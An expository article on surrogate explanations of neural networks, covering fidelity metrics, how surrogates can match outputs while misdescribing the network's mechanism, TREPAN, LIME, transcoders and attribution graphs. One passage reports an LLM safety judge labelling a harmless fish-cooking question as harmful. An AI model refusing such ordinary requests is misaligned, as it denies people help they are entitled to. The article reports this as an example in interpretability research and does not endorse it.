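# Surrogate models that match a neural network's outputs but misdescribe its mechanism

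## What surrogate explanations are and what fidelity measures

A surrogate explanation describes how a neural network, the *target model*, works by using a second, simpler model, the *surrogate*. The surrogate might be a short list of if-then rules or a formula that adds up a few terms. Researchers fit it to the target model's outputs until the two give nearly the same answers, then treat the rules or formula as a description of the network. Close agreement on answers is easy to measure, but it does not establish that the description is right.

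A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. A network for stroke patients might take age, blood pressure and a list of symptoms and return a probability of death within six months. The network computes this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own *weights*, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training program sets the weights. It starts with random ones, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

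Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the strange feature of the field: researchers can compute a network's output for any input and alter any internal value with perfect precision, yet they typically do not know how the network performs its task. A programmer who writes a rule for assessing patients has to decide on the steps first, whereas training produces weights that work without a list of the steps they carry out. The network's owner can at least look up every weight. Outsiders often have less information, because many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns predictions.

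Yet outsiders often need to understand a model. Liu and Yang (2026) write in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that a clinician or regulator who faces a prediction model wants to learn what it computes, where it is wrong and whether its unexpected patterns are real. A surrogate seems to offer a way to find out. The analyst runs the target model on a set of inputs, records its outputs and fits a simple model to those outputs instead of to the true answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes fitting the surrogate with one term that rewards agreement with the target model and another that rewards simplicity, such as few rules or a shallow tree. The user can then reason with the surrogate instead of querying the original.

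Overseers encounter surrogates that are presented as showing how a model works internally. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a score for surrogate decision trees and describes the technique as a way of "gaining a better understanding of the inner workings" of black-box models. According to the same entry, the tree is trained to minimize the difference between its predictions and the black-box model's, so its training does not take the model's inner workings into account.

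### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the target model give the same output. Write h for the target model, g for the surrogate and D for the distribution of inputs:

fidelity = P( g(x) = h(x) ), with x drawn from D

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, define fidelity as one minus the expected disagreement between the surrogate and the model. When outputs are categories such as "risky" and "not risky", this is the probability that the two give the same output.

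When the output is a number, exact matches are rare and analysts use R-squared instead. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, gives the formula for a surrogate's fit to a network:

R² = 1 − E[ (h(x) − g(x))² ] / Var( h(x) )

The numerator is the average squared gap between the two models, and the denominator is how much the target model's output varies in the first place. A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that always returns the target model's average output scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Liu and Yang had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, query 32 prediction models for stroke patients and write surrogates for them. The surrogates reached a mean R² of 0.976. The typical gap was 0.126 on the log-odds scale, which at a predicted risk of 50% is about three percentage points. (They were not light reading: the median surrogate had 128 terms.)

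For language models, fidelity is often the share of predictions that match the original model's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) replaced layers of a small language model with surrogates and found that the altered model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's 98.7% of the time.

These figures can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution of inputs they were measured on. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using homes from the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 on homes from that range but 0.29 on homes from the poorest tenth. In practice, an analyst measures fidelity on a finite sample, and the combinatorial-optimization survey distinguishes this *empirical* fidelity from the much stronger condition that g(x) = h(x) for every x in the domain.

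Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which measures how well a model's outputs match the true answers. Fidelity measures only how well a surrogate's outputs match the model's. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "reliability", the match between a model and the phenomenon, and "faithfulness", the match between an explanation and the model. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the stroke models assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 79% of the time, yet the surrogates copied those models almost exactly. Liu and Yang had also planted a flaw in 24 of the 32 models, so a good copy of one of these had to include the flaw.

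Eshbaugh's figures for medical insurance costs run the same way:

| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear surrogate against the network | 0.92 |
| Network against true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted directly to true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate against true costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate closely matches a good predictor but predicts worse than an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data. It should predict worse than the network, because a linear copy loses whatever the network gained from curves and interactions. Its shortfall against the ordinary linear model, however, must come from the network's own errors or from the particular sample. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, then with enough data the best linear fit to the network would be the same as the best linear fit to the data.

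A surrogate that predicts real-world outcomes badly may still describe the network well, so low accuracy does not disqualify it as an explanation. But a surrogate with high fidelity can still be wrong about which inputs matter to the network or how the network processes them.

### The wrong inputs

*Input reliance* is how much changing each input changes the target model's output. A surrogate can get this wrong whenever two inputs are correlated.

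Suppose a neural network decides which hospital patients to flag for urgent review. Its inputs are two yes/no entries on a form. The first records whether the patient has a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, and the second records whether the patient has a collapsed lung. Because doctors treat promptly, the two entries agree in 95% of cases. For simplicity, each is "yes" half the time. The network copies the first entry, so it flags patients with a drain. An analyst who sees only inputs and outputs fits a surrogate that copies the second entry, so it flags patients with a collapsed lung.

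| Drain | Collapsed lung | Network | Surrogate | Share of ordinary cases | Share if entries are independent and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | flag | flag | 47.5% | 25% |
| no | no | no flag | no flag | 47.5% | 25% |
| yes | no | flag | no flag | 2.5% | 25% |
| no | yes | no flag | flag | 2.5% | 25% |

The models agree in the first two rows and disagree in the last two, so fidelity on ordinary cases is 47.5 + 47.5 = 95%. If the analyst instead sets each entry by a separate coin toss, all four rows become equally common. Fidelity then falls to 50%, the same as for two unrelated coins, even though neither model has changed. Counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, R² falls from 0.80 to −1.

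Flipping only the drain entry always changes the network's output but never the surrogate's, and flipping only the lung entry does the reverse. On ordinary forms with one of these entries flipped, the two models therefore agree in only 5% of cases. The surrogate misidentifies the entry the network relies on, yet a doctor who read it would probably find it reassuring, since a collapsed lung is a sensible reason for urgent review.

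More data of the same kind would not change the 95%. In a sample of 1,000 forms, the two entries would disagree on about 50, and an analyst could work out what the network was doing by studying those 50, but not by looking only at the score. If the two entries always agreed, fidelity would be 100% and there would be no such forms to study. Lakkaraju and Bastani identify this as a general difficulty with correlated inputs, since an explanation can match a model's outputs while using entirely different inputs.

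Real language models show a similar but smaller gap. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compared eleven models in pairs on yes/no reading questions to test how well one could stand in for another. The stand-ins were existing models, not models fitted to their partners. The squared correlation between two models' outputs had a median of 0.718. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far each model's output moved. The median squared correlation between those movements was 0.451. But much of the first figure reflects both models reaching the same answer. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", the medians were 0.498 for outputs and 0.428 for movements, and among the "false" questions the gap disappeared.

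### The right inputs and the wrong steps

A target model's *mechanism* is the series of internal steps it uses to turn an input into an output. A surrogate can be right about which inputs the target model relies on and still misdescribe the mechanism.

The standard illustration is multiplication, which came up in the discussion under *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong about surrogates for a network's layers. One can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school. To compute 6 × 14, repeated addition starts at 14 and goes through 28, 42, 56 and 70 to reach 84. The school method looks up 6 × 4 = 24, writes down the 4 and carries the 2, then looks up 6 × 1 = 6 and adds the carried 2 to get 84. The two procedures agree on every pair of whole numbers and depend on both inputs to the same extent, so changing the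 inputs can't distinguish them. They differ only in their intermediate numbers. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver on a third procedure, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce human skill at multiplication, "but that is not how most humans multiply."

Researchers who replace parts of a network with more readable surrogates use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for the degree to which a surrogate's steps correspond to the target model's. Olah (2025) motivates the idea in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note written without high confidence, using the example of sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order through different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar idea precise. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the model's outputs,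 and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer match the model's. By the second standard, repeated addition is a bad explanation of the school method of multiplication, however closely their outputs match.

Researchers mostly measure agreement on outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 papers that propose ways to score explanations. For readable surrogates, it found 34 papers that score agreement on outputs and three that score what it calls internal faithfulness. The methods it describes for internal faithfulness compare which inputs matter to each model, or which changes of input would alter its answer. These methods measure input reliance, so they would rate repeated addition as a perfect account of the school method of multiplication. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states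 that if surrogates inside language models are tested only by matching outputs, two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs count as equally faithful, even when the readable parts of the surrogate correspond to nothing in the original.

### What a wrong account costs an overseer

An overseer usually wants an explanation in order to predict how the network will behave in untested situations or after someone alters it.

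Suppose the hospital moves its form to the front desk, where nurses fill it in before anyone has treated the patient. The overseer, relying on the surrogate, expects a flag for every collapsed lung, but the network flags nobody because no one has a drain yet. Or suppose the overseer thinks the network makes too many mistakes, and so pays for better scans to make the lung entry always correct. The flags don't change, because the network never used that entry.

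Errors about mechanism are harder to catch this way, but they matter when someone changes the mechanism. If a single entry in the multiplication table is corrupted so that 6 × 4 gives 26, the school method returns 86 for 6 × 14, while repeated addition, which uses no table, still returns 84. An overseer with the wrong account would look for the fault in the wrong place, or expect a repair to work that could not. One commenter on the LessWrong post cared about unfaithfulness only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and confusing the two ways of multiplying never does that while both are intact. The post also gives a more practical example, a model that answers mathematics problems. If the model works through intermediate calculations, it may cope with new problems, but if it has memorized answers, it may fail on them without warning. A surrogate that skips the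 intermediate steps cannot show an overseer which of these the model does.

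## How surrogates are built, from extracted rules to transcoders

A surrogate can describe a network's intermediate steps only if it is built using information relevant to those steps. Many methods use only the network's outputs, while others use its weights or the values passed between its layers. Researchers faced this choice in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when they began trying to turn trained networks into readable rules, a project known as rule extraction.

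### Reading weights or collecting answers

Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), introduces rule extraction with a network of a single unit. The network has five yes/no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it answers "yes" when the weighted sum is above 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other inputs are, so the rule "if 1 and 2 and not 5, then yes" has no exceptions. Two more rules, "1 and 3 and not 5" and "1 and 2 and 3", cover every other "yes". All three rules follow from the weights by arithmetic, without approximation.

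Larger networks have hidden units between the inputs and the answer. Some methods from the 1990s treated each hidden unit as a switch, wrote rules for when it turns on, and chained the rules together: unit A is on if inputs 1 and 2 are on, and the answer is "yes" if unit A or unit B is on. A reader of such a rule set learns the intermediate steps as well as the answers, provided the units really behave like switches. Craven objects that they often don't. Hidden units tend to take graded values, and a trained network often spreads one meaningful quantity over many units, so the rules for a single unit may mean nothing to a reader. They also pile up as the network grows. (Craven calls these methods "local" because they go unit by unit. They are not local surrogates.)

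Other methods looked for rules that go directly from inputs to answer. With 20 yes/no inputs there are 3²⁰ possible rules, about 3.5 billion, because a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off or leave it out. Craven describes a method by Sebastian Thrun that uses the weights to calculate the range of values each unit could take, and can thereby prove that a rule holds for all the inputs it covers. These rules still describe only the network's answers, so access to the weights does not by itself produce an account of the mechanism.

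A simpler option is to ignore the weights and query the network. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) calls this approach "pedagogical" and contrasts it with "open-box" extraction. Open-box methods can reproduce a network exactly, but each suits only certain kinds of network, and the result may be too complex to read. Pedagogical methods work on any model but don't guarantee any particular level of fidelity.

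### TREPAN

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It produces a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests. An input starts at the top, each test sends it down one branch, and the leaf it reaches gives the answer.

1. Run the network on its training examples and replace every true label with the network's answer. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
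2. Choose the leaf n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Here reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the tree's fidelity on those inputs.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples arrive at that leaf, generate more. Draw a random value for each input, subject to the tests on the path to the leaf, and have the network label the result.
4. Find the test on a single input that best separates the network's answers. Then try to extend it into an *m-of-n* test, such as "at least two of: over 60, chest pain during exercise, high cholesterol". Add one condition at a time, either keeping m as it is or raising it by one, as long as the separation improves.
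5. Split the leaf with that test. Close a new leaf if further queries give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs arriving there get the same answer from the network.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the tree has 15 tests.

Step 2 makes the search "best-first". Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, where the tree and network agree 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where they agree 50% of the time. The leaves' scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN splits the second leaf because there is more disagreement to remove there.

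The generated inputs in step 3 matter because they can show which of two correlated entries a network uses. The hospital network flags patients with a chest drain. If the drain and collapsed-lung entries always agree in a small set of training forms, a tree fitted to those forms alone could test either entry. TREPAN draws each entry's value separately, so its generated forms would include drains without collapsed lungs, and the network's outputs on those forms would show which entry it uses.

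However, independent draws produce combinations that never occur in practice, and a short tree that uses its tests on them will fit real cases less well. In Craven's thesis, the program therefore re-estimates how common each value is lower in the tree, using the examples that reach that point, which preserves some of the links between inputs. This makes the generated inputs more realistic but less useful for telling correlated inputs apart.

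Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most 40 hidden units. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and inferring US Congress members' party from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree from the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
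| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA: promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| DNA: protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

A tree that TREPAN builds to copy the network predicts the true labels better than a tree that C4.5 learns directly from the data, though the difference is not statistically significant on promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins). Johansson and colleagues give the usual explanation, that a well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in the data. TREPAN can also get as many labelled examples as it needs, while C4.5 runs short of data near the bottom of its tree. These are good reasons to use TREPAN's trees as predictors, but the trees vary in how well they describe the network. On promoters, the tree and the network disagree on one sequence in seven.

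The fidelity score can also make a tree look worse than it is. In his thesis, Craven applied TREPAN to a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with a single test agreed with the network on the direction of nearly 80% of daily moves, and adding tests hardly helped. Yet in simulated trading, the profits and losses from the tree's forecasts closely tracked those from the network's. According to Craven, the network's forecasts clustered around zero, where the two models often disagreed about the sign of a tiny change, but the tree followed the network on the large moves.

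What may a reader of the tree conclude? Craven and Shavlik motivate their work by saying that people who rely on a learning system must understand "how it arrives at its decisions". What TREPAN optimises is narrower, namely which inputs get which answer. No step looks at a hidden unit, and Craven and Shavlik point out that the same program could extract trees from a system that is not a neural network at all. (The name, according to a footnote in the thesis, also stands for "Trees parroting networks".)

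Johansson and colleagues say that pedagogical extraction produces a model that reveals "the exact reasoning used for every possible prediction". That is true if the tree replaces the network. If the network stays in use, the tree gives the exact reasoning only for its own predictions. Johansson and colleagues partly address this by giving a calibrated estimate of fidelity for every leaf. In their main example, a tree imitates a network with 91,456 parameters that predicts whether a molecule will block a certain enzyme. Some leaves almost always match the network and others are doubtful, so a chemist can see for which molecules the tree is a safe substitute.

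### Distilled trees

TREPAN learns from the network's final choice of class. But a network usually assigns a probability to every class, and *distillation* trains a smaller model on all of these probabilities. If the network gives a picture of a 7 a 90% probability of being a "seven" and 8% of being a "one", the smaller model can learn something about ones from that picture as well.

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used distillation to train a decision tree. Each test in the tree computes a weighted sum of all the input's pixels and converts it into a probability of going right. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that is the same for every input. Because the tree's probabilities change smoothly with its weights, it can be trained by gradient descent, like a network. Training pushes each leaf to match the network's probabilities,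 in proportion to how likely the input is to reach that leaf. A penalty discourages tests that send nearly all inputs down one side.

Acharya (2024) summarises Frosst and Hinton's results on a standard set of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A soft tree with eight levels of tests reached 94.45% when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained on the network's probabilities. The latter tree errs on 3.24% of images and the network on 0.79%, so the two disagree on between 2.45% and 4.03% of images, which puts the tree's fidelity between about 96% and 97.5%.

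Frosst and Hinton are more careful than most in what they claim. They say that networks are hard to explain because they spread information over many units, and propose to express the same knowledge in a decision tree, which relies on hierarchical decisions instead. This explains the tree's decisions, and they are open about the tree working differently from the network.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) states a common assumption, that if a surrogate is similar enough to the black-box model, "it can be interpreted in its place". Random forests are a good test of this assumption because their mechanism is known. Each forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that compiles a forest into a single tree of minimal size with the same output for every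 possible input. This tree has perfect fidelity on any distribution, but it doesn't use voting. *Interpreting Random Forests* also covers the opposite approach, which picks one tree from the forest to represent the rest. That tree is a real part of the mechanism, but its output can differ from the forest's because the other trees can outvote it.

In everyday use the procedure is simpler than TREPAN. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, fits a tree at most three levels deep to a network's predictions on its training data, in a few lines of code. The code generates no new examples, so it lacks TREPAN's means of telling correlated features apart.

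*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a tree method that does use the network's internal values. It converts networks into trees in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which is faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. The speed depends on the assumption that, for each path of the tree, a weighted sum of those internal values shows whether an input satisfies the tests along the path. Where the assumption holds, the tree's intermediate results do exist inside the network. But because the algorithm assumes this, it is not evidence that ordinary networks are like that.

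### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

A short decision tree cannot match a large network's outputs across all its inputs. Local surrogates instead describe the network's behaviour near one input. The most influential is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced for text and images in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

LIME first describes the input x in terms a person can follow. For a text these are the words it contains, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels. It makes altered copies by deleting a random selection of them, runs the target model h on each copy z, and looks for the surrogate g that minimises

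L(h, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · ( h(z) − g(z′) )²

The vector z′ uses ones and zeros to show which words remain in the copy. The weight π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² ) shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, where D measures distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls. The term Ω penalises complexity. In the standard version, g is a weighted sum of at most K words, and Ω is infinite for anything longer. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a statistical shortcut, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares. The reader sees a short list of words, each with a number for how strongly it pushed the prediction up or down.

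Suppose a network rates how likely a film review is to be positive, and the review is "not bad". There are four versions to try:

| Version | Network's output |
|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| (empty) | 0.5 |

If LIME draws all four versions equally often and fits a constant plus one coefficient per word, the result depends on how much each deleted word reduces a version's weight in the fit.

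| Weight factor per deleted word | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "bad" | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all versions count the same) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Deleting "bad" always changes the output by 0.4, but its coefficient in the top row is zero, which would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the network ignores the word. The deletion lowers the output when "not" is present and raises it when "not" is missing, so the two effects cancel in the average. In the bottom row, nearly all the weight is on the original review and the versions one deletion away, so the coefficients instead approach the effect of deleting a single word from this particular review (0.7 for "not", 0.4 for "bad"). Fidelity improves as the neighbourhood shrinks, but only because fewer versions of the review carry much weight, and even the best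 row doesn't show that the network treats the two words as a pair.

LIME's relatives differ mainly in this choice. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, compared six of them and found general agreement that a local surrogate should reflect the model near the input, but no agreement on what "near" means. For tabular data, LIME samples from a bell curve centred on the input. GSLS first finds the closest point at which the model changes its answer and samples around that. KernelSHAP weights its samples so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, a game-theory measure that averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. For the review, the Shapley values are 0.30 and 0.00, as in the top row. So KernelSHAP and a narrowly tuned LIME would give different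 answers about whether "bad" matters, and neither answer would be a mistake. Poyiadzi and colleagues show such a conflict on real data, using LIME and KernelSHAP at their default settings to explain one prediction of a random forest.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore recommends that analysts report how they defined the neighbourhood, in what share of test cases the local fit was acceptable, and where local and global surrogates contradict each other. A good fit is harder to achieve in deeper networks. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) trained networks with more and more layers on five datasets, and the R² of LIME's linear surrogate fell faster than that of two kinds of tree. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate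 of the fit. The features a surrogate uses also limit which behaviour it can describe. For example, if a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches can express that.

Ribeiro and colleagues invite readers to conclude from a LIME explanation which inputs a model relies on. In one of their examples, a doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a diagnosis of flu and that "no fatigue" counted against it, then decides whether to trust the diagnosis. Such lists can expose faults. In another example, a program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94% of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" was in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. However, a LIME explanation doesn't describe any steps between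 the words and the answer.

Local surrogates can also be used to build a global one. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, use LIME to describe the policy of a "judge", a language model that labels requests as harmful or harmless. For example, one judge labelled the request "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. A second language model proposes reasons for and against that label. LIME finds the words that influenced the judge's label ("cut off" towards harmful, "fish" and "cooking" towards harmless), and another model call discards any reason those words don't support. This leaves a rule such as "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context". A program then groups similar reasons from many requests, gives each group a common label and merges the rules into a short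 policy.

For a judge named Granite Guardian, the policies' fidelity ranged from 0.98 on one set of requests, HarmBench, to 0.71 on another, BeaverTails. The high figure is less impressive than it looks because HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a surrogate that called everything harmful would agree with any competent judge almost every time. BeaverTails mixes harmful and harmless material. Gajcin and colleagues also write that their method verifies that the reasons are sufficient to flip the judge's decision. But in the verification step they describe, a language model only checks whether a reason fits the meaning of LIME's words. The step does not involve changing the request and running the judge again.

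### Transcoders

A *transcoder* stands in for one layer of a network, unlike the surrogates described so far, which stand in for the whole network. A language model represents each token of its text as a vector, a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. The MLP's individual units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

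Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a wider network in which few units are active at a time. For an input vector x:

z = ReLU( W_enc x + b_enc )

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one *feature*. The matrix W_enc determines what each feature responds to, and W_dec determines what it adds to the output when active. The training program adjusts both matrices and the constants b to minimise

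‖ MLP(x) − TC(x) ‖² + λ ‖ z ‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared gap between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The second adds up the activations and so penalises explanations that use many features at once, with λ setting the exchange rate between the two. (A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, has the same design but learns to reproduce its own input. It describes the values at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation.)

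Fitting one layer at a time constrains the surrogate more than matching only the network's final answer. If transcoders copy every MLP well, the altered network has to pass nearly the same vectors from layer to layer as the original. Many wrong accounts that would satisfy TREPAN's objective fail that requirement. But a transcoder can still misdescribe how an MLP computes its output. The reconstruction loss covers only the output itself, and the sparsity penalty favours the account with the fewest active features, whether or not the MLP works that way. Researchers have since built small networks in which transcoders go wrong for this reason.

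Dunefsky and colleagues checked readability by inspecting 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's. One feature in another model responded most to word endings such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests that it detects eastern European surnames.

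The design also makes it easy to compute an *attribution*, the amount that one feature contributes to another in a later layer. The attribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which measures how well the direction the earlier feature writes matches the direction the later one reads. This number depends only on the weights, so an analyst can study how two features connect in general as well as on a particular text.

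### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, extended the idea to all layers at once. In their *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from the vector at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With a for the features' activations, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

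ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

and training minimises the squared gap between ŷ(ℓ) and the true output, added up over layers, plus a sparsity penalty

λ Σ tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ ), summed over all features i and all layers

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off, so increasing the activation of an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 30 million features on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

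The cross-layer design makes the resulting diagrams much simpler. When a network carries out a computation over several layers, a single feature in the surrogate can deliver the result to all of them at once. The surrogate can therefore skip steps the network takes, which is the complaint in the title of the LessWrong post on cross-layer transcoders.

Swapping every MLP for its reconstruction gives a *replacement model*. Small errors build up from layer to layer, and the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They record the original's run on that prompt, fix the attention patterns at their recorded values, and add to each reconstruction whatever correction it needs to equal the true MLP output. On that prompt,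 the local replacement model matches the original exactly, at every layer and in the final answer. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features are the right ones. Ameisen and colleagues say that the match does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

With attention fixed, the remaining connections between features are simple sums, which researchers can draw as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible next tokens. Each arrow's value is the source's activation times the strength of the connection, and the values of the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a pruning program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which loses a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Researchers then sort the remaining features by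 hand into labelled groups.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9 and others that estimate the sum. These paths meet in features for 95. The graph is meant to show that the model combines partial estimates rather than carrying a one as schoolchildren learn to. That is a far more ambitious claim than a LIME explanation or a TREPAN tree makes. Ameisen and colleagues test it on the original model instead of relying on fidelity. They suppress the features in one group and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

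Attribution graphs show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model's attention moved it. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) address this gap by returning to the oldest technique, reading rules from weights. They derive rules such as "a Canadian city, then later 'speaks', promotes 'English'" from the attention weights of the language model GPT-2 small. About 100 such rules describe most features well, though less well in later layers. They also found that another item in the text often suppresses a feature's expected response, in more than a quarter of cases even in the first layer. Someone looking only at texts that activate a feature would easily miss this, because those texts don't include the suppressed cases.

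Another way to tie rules to a model's internals is to disable parts of the model and see what changes. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) complain that most rule extraction produces surrogates with no grounding in the model's parts. Their program first fits rules to a language model's successes and failures at arithmetic. It then searches for internal values that change the outcome when ablated (here, replaced by their average), and learns a rule for when each one matters, with conditions such as "first operand divisible by 3". Ablating all the values it found made the models fail on at least 97.6% of the sums they had got right. Across all tasks, the program found 1,749 such values, but it found rules that predicted their effect well for only 399. Those rules make a claim about mechanism,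 because they describe when a part matters to the answer, but they do not describe what the part computes.

### The families compared

None of the fitted surrogates has a term in its objective for mechanistic faithfulness. Limits on tree size, LIME's cap on words and the transcoder's sparsity penalty all make the surrogate easier to read, but they make it more faithful only if the network's computation is simple in the same sense. Transcoders come closest to optimizing for faithfulness, because matching each MLP's output constrains what passes between layers.

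| Family | Scope | Access needed | Training signal | Does the objective reward the right mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-by-unit rule extraction | Whole network | Weights | None: the rules come from the weights | No objective, but correct if units act as switches |
| TREPAN | All inputs | Queries | The network's chosen class, on real and generated inputs | No |
| Soft decision tree | All inputs | Queries that return probabilities | The network's probabilities for every class | No |
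| LIME | Near one input | Queries | The network's outputs on altered copies, weighted by closeness | No |
| Transcoder | One MLP, all inputs | Values inside the network | The MLP's output | Between layers, not within one |
| Cross-layer transcoder | All MLPs, all inputs | Values inside the network | The output of every MLP | Only through the MLP outputs it has to match |
| Attribution graph | One prompt | Weights and internal values | None beyond the transcoder's: corrections force an exact match | No |

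## Mathematical results on what matching outputs leaves open

A training objective can lead to the right account of a network's mechanism without directly rewarding it, as long as only one account fits the evidence. This property is called *identifiability*. Matching the network's outputs on a dataset doesn't guarantee it, because more than one account can fit the same outputs. An analyst can rule out some accounts by testing more inputs or by experimenting on the network's internal values, but some wrong accounts will provably still fit the evidence unless the analyst also makes assumptions about the network.

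### Correlated inputs

In the hospital example, a surrogate that read the wrong entry on a form reached 95% fidelity because that entry usually matched the correct one. The general result takes only a few lines to prove.

Call the network's inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_d. Suppose that on every input the distribution D can produce, the others determine x₁, so that x₁ = r(x₂, …, x_d) for some function r. Define the surrogate

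g(x) = h( r(x₂, …, x_d), x₂, …, x_d )

On any input from D, r(x₂, …, x_d) equals x₁, so g(x) = h(x) and the fidelity is 1, even though g does not use x₁. For example, if the network returns x₁, the surrogate reproduces that output on D using only the other inputs.

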